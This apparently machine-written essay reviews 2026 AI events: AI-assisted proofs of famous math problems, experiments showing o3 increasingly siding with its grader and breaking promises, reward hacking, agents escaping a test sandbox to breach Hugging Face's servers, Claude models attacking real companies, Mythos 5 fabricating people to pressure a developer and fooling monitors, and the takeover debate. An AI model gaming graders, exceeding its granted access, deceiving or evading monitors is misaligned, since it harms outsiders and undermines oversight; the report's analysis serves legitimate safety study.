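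OpenAI's staff chose the problem. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each question, so that some groups tried to prove that fluids always behave smoothly and others the opposite. They also set some easier questions, and nearly 100 agents answered one of these in about 50 hours by showing that a fluid without viscosity can reach infinite speed with no outside force.

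The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. The staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

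Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. This is a fair description, because the staff decided where to put the effort but cannot have directed most of the steps. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) on the problem, or roughly 100 billion words. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 700 years to read them.

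### The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and a way of extending it to values of s for which the sum itself makes no sense. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis was that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is exactly ½. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, for example, and there are 78,498, so the error is about 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which for a million is 1,000.

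Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The next day, specialists from the Lean community confirmed that the steps were valid and that the statement matched Riemann's.

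Alpöge supplied the starting point. In a letter quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he had wanted to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." As an example for other mathematicians, he said the argument needed a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X.

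In the same letter, Alpöge acknowledged having only a limited mastery of some of the mathematics (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). He could not have given the machine an argument that he didn't yet follow himself. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier for people to find out why it works.

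In September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one researcher directed dozens of agents, which took 11 days to write the first complete version that a computer could check. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the agents had to fill in every detail that human readers take for granted. Their proof is evidence of speed and accuracy, the qualities for which Arthur Samuel praised his checkers program, but it offers little evidence on whether a machine can find an argument that nobody had.

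### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI set to work after hearing a rumour that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved Navier–Stokes. The rumour was partly wrong. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, they had proved that a fluid with no viscosity can reach infinite speed under an outside force, which is a step towards solving the full problem.

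Live Science reported in September that, by Buckmaster's account, OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. He had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, which raised the question of whether its model had learned from what he typed. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before its release. According to Live Science, the company also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. In its own announcement, OpenAI is a little more guarded. It says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It recognises their priority for the result they proved and says that its own proofs are significantly different.

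Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI holds most of the relevant records, although it says it offered to show the two mathematicians all its prompts. The dispute matters for deciding who deserves the credit and, as Axios points out, for researchers who wonder whether they can safely use a company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

It matters much less for the ability claim. Even if Buckmaster's suspicion is correct and the agents started from his idea, they still had to make it work in a fluid with viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion and so makes infinite speed harder to reach. The idea would also have come from a user of the system, not from its programmers. A machine that can use one person's unpublished method to solve a problem its makers could not solve is not limited to what its makers know.

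On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he also announced a solution to Navier–Stokes with Buckmaster that needs no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as stronger than OpenAI's solution.

### What is left of the ability claim

Defenders of the ability claim can correctly say that these systems draw on centuries of human work, and that people chose the problems and directed the agents. In October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that the proof used many things people had "toyed with". He thought those people might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

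People may also have been closer to a proof than they seemed. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without AI for nearly twelve years, and he released an incomplete draft on the day Alpöge released his proof. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, considered the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. If Masullo can repair his draft, people could have solved the problem without AI. Conrad's criticism is reasonable as a view of how mathematicians ought to work, but it does not support the ability claim, which requires the human partner to understand at least as much as the machine.

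The point about human work explains where the machines' ability came from, but not how great it is. Turing made the same point in 1948 when he compared a teacher and a pupil. Putting together ideas that many experts had considered but failed to combine is itself an ability, and here a very valuable one.

The point about direction is stronger, since nobody has shown that these agents would have worked on Navier–Stokes if OpenAI had not told them to. But that concerns their aims, and does not show that they were less able than the people who instructed them.

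A takeover would also require ability beyond mathematics. Understanding AI suggests that a system could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including research on making AI better. These views are compatible because Lean can check at once whether a step is valid, so a system can try millions of steps and keep the valid ones, whereas wedding plans can't be tested millions of times. How far the ability extends then depends on how much other work has a quick and reliable test. Running a program quickly shows whether it works, but a plan to win people's trust may take years to succeed or fail.

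An anecdote from November illustrates how uneven these abilities can be. Someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, and it answered 0.05 per cent. People did not do much better. Five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that a proof would need something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date.

### Unwritten, unwanted and persistent

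The proofs don't count against the aims claim, because the agents were doing what people had asked. Evidence on that claim comes from experiments, and readers often confuse three things in them.

Behaviour is unwritten if no programmer specified it. Claude's choice of √X was unwritten, but everyone involved was delighted with it. Behaviour is unwanted if the people responsible would have prevented it had they foreseen it, as when an evolved program deleted the files containing the right answers. A system has a persistent aim if it keeps working towards the same result in different situations and changes its methods when they stop working. Only a persistent aim that the makers neither specified nor wanted could refute the aims claim.

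To look for an aim, researchers therefore have to change the situation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead. The two behaviours look the same as long as the coin is at the right-hand end, so someone has to move the coin to tell them apart.

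Brown and Young (2026) ran similar experiments on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and then put them in more than 250 environments unlike the ones they had trained in. Such agents often pursue goals that nobody intended, and Brown and Young found that the salient features of an environment strongly influenced this. Their results make it hard to dismiss the coin example as a fluke, though an agent that goes after the wrong object in a test environment is very different from one that resists its makers.

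### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, an automatic grader scores each attempt. A model can get high scores by doing the task well, or by working out what the grader checks and aiming for that. If the grader is good, both approaches produce the same answers. Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research studied which approach OpenAI's model o3 was learning, using versions saved at four stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

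Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by generating thousands of fake memos, articles and training manuals and training the model on them, so that it absorbed their contents as it had absorbed facts from the internet. If they had simply told the model what its grader liked, it might have suspected a test. The documents described what different authorities preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

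An early form of the experiment failed in an instructive way. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that European law favoured a certain programming style. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must support European law. To avoid this, they set two authorities against each other. One copy of o3 learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that the leadership preferred single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use double quotation marks, then

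gap = R₁ − R₂

The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both authorities, 1 for one that always follows the grader, and −1 for one that always follows the leadership. The researchers then converted the two shares to a scale that can still show a change when a share is already near 0 or 100 per cent.

They repeated this for three matters of style and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law), which took 36 altered copies of o3 at each stage. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on simple programming tasks and mixed on two of the other tests.

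Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. o3 had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. Some copies of o3 had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while the leadership demanded honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often o3 broke its promise.

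| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent shows little about the effect of the documents, because the late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of them. The 9 per cent is more informative. Copies that believed the leadership wanted the task finished and only the grader wanted honesty usually kept their promise, and a developer who saw only that result would have thought the model honest. A second test, in which o3 had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

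o3 did not follow a fixed habit of lying or of using a certain quotation mark. When its beliefs about the grader changed, its behaviour changed with them, which is how a system with an aim would behave. But Samuel would have had an answer. People built the grader and chose to train the model for high scores, so the model was pursuing something they had specified. What they specified was not what they wanted, but Wiener had already warned of that in 1960.

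The answer is not quite complete, because nobody instructed the model to care about scores. OpenAI hoped the model would learn to program well, but it learned, at least in part, to find out what was being marked. The experiment therefore refutes the view that a machine will have only the purposes its makers want it to have. It does not refute the strict form of the aims claim, because the makers did ask for a high score. It also cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

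The evidence about changes during training is also limited, because all of it came from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks. On 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in the right way, a problem that Højmark and colleagues had warned about.

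Their method did pass one independent check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded their programs. The average gap in the grader's favour on one matter of style had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of them, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in the other, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

### Why training might favour such a habit

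If o3's tendency is real, it needs an explanation that does not assume a ghost in the machine. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows one from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. The equation splits the change in how common a trait is into selection, which depends on whether the trait goes together with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself. If only selection is at work, then

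change in average trait = Cov(score, trait) / average score

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if attempts with the trait tend to score higher than attempts without it.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 attempts by a model include reasoning about its grader. Those attempts score 0.9 on average and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.58. The covariance between this trait and the score is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.064. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score, the trait's share of attempts will rise in one round by 0.064 / 0.58, or about 0.11, from 20 to about 31 per cent. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the trait need not cause the higher scores, as long as it occurs alongside whatever does.

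*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the idea by training a model on school-level mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracking patterns of activity inside it. A pattern's initial link to success indicated whether training would strengthen or weaken it. The size of the change was harder to predict, since the link can change as the model learns.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, followed on 3 December. The paper, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

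An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 1,000 chances to be rewarded, as many as a general strategy such as working out what the grader wants. If the developer spreads them over 100 environments, each local trick has only 10 chances, while the general strategy still has 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, had similarly found in a toy model that enough variety in training can make thinking about reward a dominant habit, even in an AI that starts out very unlikely to do it.

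This is uncomfortable for developers, because varied training is also the usual way to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson, as the program that ran to the right had done. But the argument assumes that the model already thinks about its grader sometimes, because selection cannot strengthen something that never occurs. It also assumes that this habit carries over from one environment to another and earns more reward than simply doing the task well. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety therefore favours general skills, and whether it makes a model more honest or more calculating depends on which of those skills the graders reward.

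### How far bad habits spread

In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a related experiment, a model trained to give birds their nineteenth-century names began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

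Nobody wrote any of this behaviour, and in the insecure-code case nobody wanted it either. But it is poor evidence of a persistent aim, because admiring Hitler and giving bad medical advice do not lead to any common result. The model seems to have learned to act like a certain kind of person, which can be dangerous without involving a plan. Some people who worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, saw good news in the result, because a little good conduct might spread as widely as a little bad conduct had.

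In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a narrower effect. They trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. It readily cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. But it refused, as the normal version did, when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and it also refused when someone urged it to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things only by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

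Hacker Opus comes closer to having a persistent aim than Evans's model does, since it found different ways to cheat in different tasks. But the aim disappeared when there was no sign of a grader. That should reassure people who expect any misbehaviour in training to turn a model against them in every setting. It is less reassuring for anyone who plans to use such a model as an agent, because many of the jobs people give to agents closely resemble graded tasks.

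A related weakness of tests is that a model may notice it is being tested, and it can then behave worse than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be partly because a model that sees an obstacle in a test as a puzzle to solve is more likely to try to get round it. The tests were still somewhat useful, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

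## Access that nobody granted: tests and incidents, 2025 and 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models they were testing had attacked people or organisations unconnected to the tests. These reports bear on the narrower version of the access claim that its supporters could still defend after the worm of 1988, which is that a program cannot break in unless a person has shown it how.

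### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into some of the computers that run its service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were. Its own AI tools had detected the attack from its security records, and the company had reported it to law enforcement.

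The agents were OpenAI's, and they had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. It allowed the agents to attack the targets in the test and to install software through one internal service, but not to use the internet. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service.

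OpenAI stated in its August technical report that the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and digital keys, some internal data and four private collections of code. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models or datasets.

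Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew it had caused one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found evidence connecting the alert to the attack.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents passing messages to each other and using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. OpenAI shut down the affected copy of the service and made repairs. It restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

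Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

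OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, as o3 had increasingly done in the experiments on quotation marks and broken promises.

The case refutes both versions of the access claim. Hugging Face had not authorised any of this, and no person had shown the agents the flaw that let them out. The models had learned a great deal of general computer security in training, but if that counts as showing a program how to break in, the narrower claim gives no reason to feel safe, because every leading model has such knowledge.

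### Organisations that were not part of the exercise

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three incidents it found. In each, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

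| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | A security company's systems, after harmful software that the model had released ran on 15 outside computers | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | An unrelated company's online application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

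Mythos 5 needed a phone number for an intermediate step and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. All of them failed, and it found a way to do without. Nobody had told it to get money, but it tried to only as a step towards the task it had been given.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything, although the first incident dated from April. These cases did less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but in that respect they are more worrying, because people cannot revoke access they do not know about.

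In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether they reliably act as people intend). It said the models had done what the test asked while wrongly believing that everything around them was simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

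Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident without the rest of the record, those copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called the model's conduct reckless.

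The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it in the same way. The company also found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents.

A mistake in setting up the test had left these models a way out of confinement, so they did not have to break out. But the organisations whose systems they entered had not agreed to take part, so the access was still unauthorised.

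### A developer who refused

According to the access reply, a machine might also achieve its goals by persuading people. For a long time the best-known evidence was Eliezer Yudkowsky's two role-plays from 2002, in which a human played the AI. In late July 2026, a real AI system tried to persuade a stranger.

AISI (2026) had been testing models' ability to attack imitation corporate networks. It deliberately gave them internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, but did not permit them to involve outsiders. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models made 122 attempts between them. In 10 of these, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

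In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure a software developer to accept harmful code. Another user warned that the code was malicious, and the developer refused it. AISI's security monitoring then flagged unusual traffic, and its staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. AISI has found no harm to anyone outside.

The one documented attempt failed against an ordinary person who didn't know an AI was involved. That is mildly reassuring, but a system that can write to one developer can write to thousands, and only one of them has to agree.

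### What a weakened sandbox measures

The incidents show that models can gain access nobody granted them, but not how often this happens. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks required a model to leave the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

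| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5, which did worst of the five models, is also the one that attacked the developer. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The two best models differ by only about four scenarios in 1,800, too few to be meaningful.

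A test in a weakened sandbox shows how readily a model will escape if it easily can, but not whether it could escape a secure sandbox. Evidence of that ability has to come from elsewhere, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or a smaller case in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the smaller case as low severity.

The figures are not forecasts for ordinary work either, since few ordinary tasks are impossible without breaking a rule. But a low rate adds up when people use a model a great deal. If a company gave Mythos 5.2 a hundred tasks like those in the test, and each carried an independent 3.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one trespass would be

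1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

or 96 per cent.

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, noted that the company had found signs of such awareness influencing the model's choices in 43 per cent of one set of audit records, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post complained that Anthropic had said little or nothing about whether the influence was for better or worse.

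The complaint is justified. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of the scenarios, never leaves the sandbox in those, and leaves it in 6.2 per cent of the others. Its overall rate is 3.1 per cent, but its rate in real use, where it suspects nothing, would be 6.2 per cent. If it instead leaves the sandbox only when it suspects a test, the overall rate could still be 3.1 per cent, but the rate in real use would be zero.

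AISI's researchers recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence, rather than dismissing it as play-acting, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

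Developers also rely on monitors, which are often AI models that read another model's actions and reasoning and raise an alarm. In December AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Anthropic had already seen one such failure when it ran its new monitors over the records of its incidents. The monitors designed to read the reasoning after the event missed Mythos 5's attack because its reasoning had convinced them that the targets were not real. A separate set, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

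### Access that people hand over

An agent does not need to break into a system if people have already given it the access it needs. AISI observes that people increasingly use AI systems as agents for long tasks with growing autonomy, and much of this work requires access. Anthropic sells a service that monitors a company's private code as it changes, and it has begun to offer laboratories and manufacturers a standard way for agents to operate physical devices. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permission, then either blocks it or asks the user. People who use this mode delegate part of supervising the agent as well as the work itself.

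These products show what kinds of access companies are willing to offer, but not how many organisations have adopted them or how much those organisations let their agents do. The best-documented example of the risk comes from OpenAI, which had given its agents a shared credential for an internal service so that they could install software. The agents used this access to leave messages for one another, and at first they did not need to exploit any flaw to do so. An agent with permission to write files can write them for purposes its owner did not intend, because the computer checks only the permission.

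OpenAI could have given each agent less access before the incident, and it did so afterwards. It acknowledged that the stricter controls slowed its research. Norbert Wiener had expected this conflict between speed and control. A commentator named Gan told Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press that safety increasingly depends on deciding what authority agents have and which actions need approval. That is good advice, but an organisation that follows it more strictly than its competitors will usually get less work out of its agents.

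### Did people grant it after all?

Defenders of the access claim can reasonably answer that people had, in effect, given the models all the access they gained in these incidents. People told the models to attack computers, gave them the tools and switched off the safeguards. Anthropic's instructions set no boundaries, and its partner's test left the internet connection open. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that some observers pointed out at the time that the safeguards were off, and it also mentions a similar case that Meta disclosed in August.

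The safeguards do make a large difference. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, and found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold. A reduction of that size would leave about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it might leave none, since most of the 700 joined only after reading other agents' messages.

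But that answer is mistaken, because permission to attack one computer does not extend to another. A homeowner can hire a locksmith to open his own front door, but he cannot authorise the locksmith to open his neighbour's. Only Hugging Face could give permission to enter its servers.

Some agents attacked systems without being instructed to. In May, during training, OpenAI asked an agent without internet access to complete a spreadsheet using online documents. The agent tried to get access by breaking into the internal service, but failed. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website display a particular time, but the site provided no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine it was working on and changed the time. OpenAI's training procedure then rewarded it for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely.

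Defenders of the access claim can still rightly say that people are to blame, because people built the systems, chose the rewards and ignored the alerts. That is a good reason to hold companies accountable, and Anthropic itself wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But who is responsible is a separate question from what machines can do. If people count as having granted any access their systems manage to take, the access claim is true by definition, and its being true would not make Hugging Face any safer.

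### How far this is from losing control

Unauthorised access differs from takeover because people can often get the access back. On 20 July OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and by 25 July they had stopped all use of the model that did most of the damage. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents had worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive anyone who might review their work.

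The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, concluded that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. According to the Korea Times, the report called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents. Those incidents are evidence of stronger abilities than "early signs" suggests, particularly in finding new flaws and in coordinating hundreds of agents. They do not contradict the conclusion about loss of control, because in every case people regained control within days of finding out.

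People can stay in control only if they can remove a system's access faster than the system can regain it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the internal service and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI ended this by cutting its research agents off from the service completely. It could do so because only its own research depended on the service.

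## The public argument in the autumn of 2026

The summer's break-ins alarmed people who worked on AI, but it took a resignation to bring the argument about takeover to the general public.

### A resignation, an estimate and a forecast

On 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his central claim, that AI developers sincerely think it may kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said that people at Anthropic had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He hoped that American companies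 would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Such warnings were not new. Newport recalled in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he had heard in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. He was more shocked that people still working at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also wrote that the risk from existing models was low. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how people would die.

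Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of infected computers under remote control. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

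Many reports of this warning left out its conditions. Amodei was describing a swarm more capable than the July agents but with a similar tendency to do things nobody wanted. Greater capability is likely, given how fast models have improved, but it is less certain that the tendency will persist, because developers can reduce it. Mythos 5.2, which came out two months after the essay, broke out of Anthropic's weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had, though it also suspected more often that it was in a test.

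In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, some experts said that taking over the entire internet was far-fetched because it is so divided. They may be right about the entire internet, but a botnet could cause serious disruption with much less, as the worm of 1988 did. It would count as a takeover, though, only if people could not clean the infected machines faster than the agents could reinfect them.

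Opinion polls are a poor guide to what these events changed. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a Blue Rose Research chart in which 64 per cent of about 2,300 respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The chart is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, so it can show little of the post's effect. Franzen also mentions that critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

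### The Hinton Lectures and the staff who would not give their names

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

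He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens in the world and nobody could stop them. Anyone who tried, even the president of the United States, would be like one person trying to stop the American army. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes the systems in this definition as pursuing their own goals, whereas Myle, in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, describes them as pursuing goals that people assigned. The difference matters for the claim about aims, but people would lose control in both cases.

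Christiano acknowledged that he had no mathematical model and that any number was a subjective opinion. The figures he and Hubinger gave are also hard to compare, because they cover different events, periods and conditions.

| Speaker | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
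| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | 3 years | About 50% if companies go as fast as possible |

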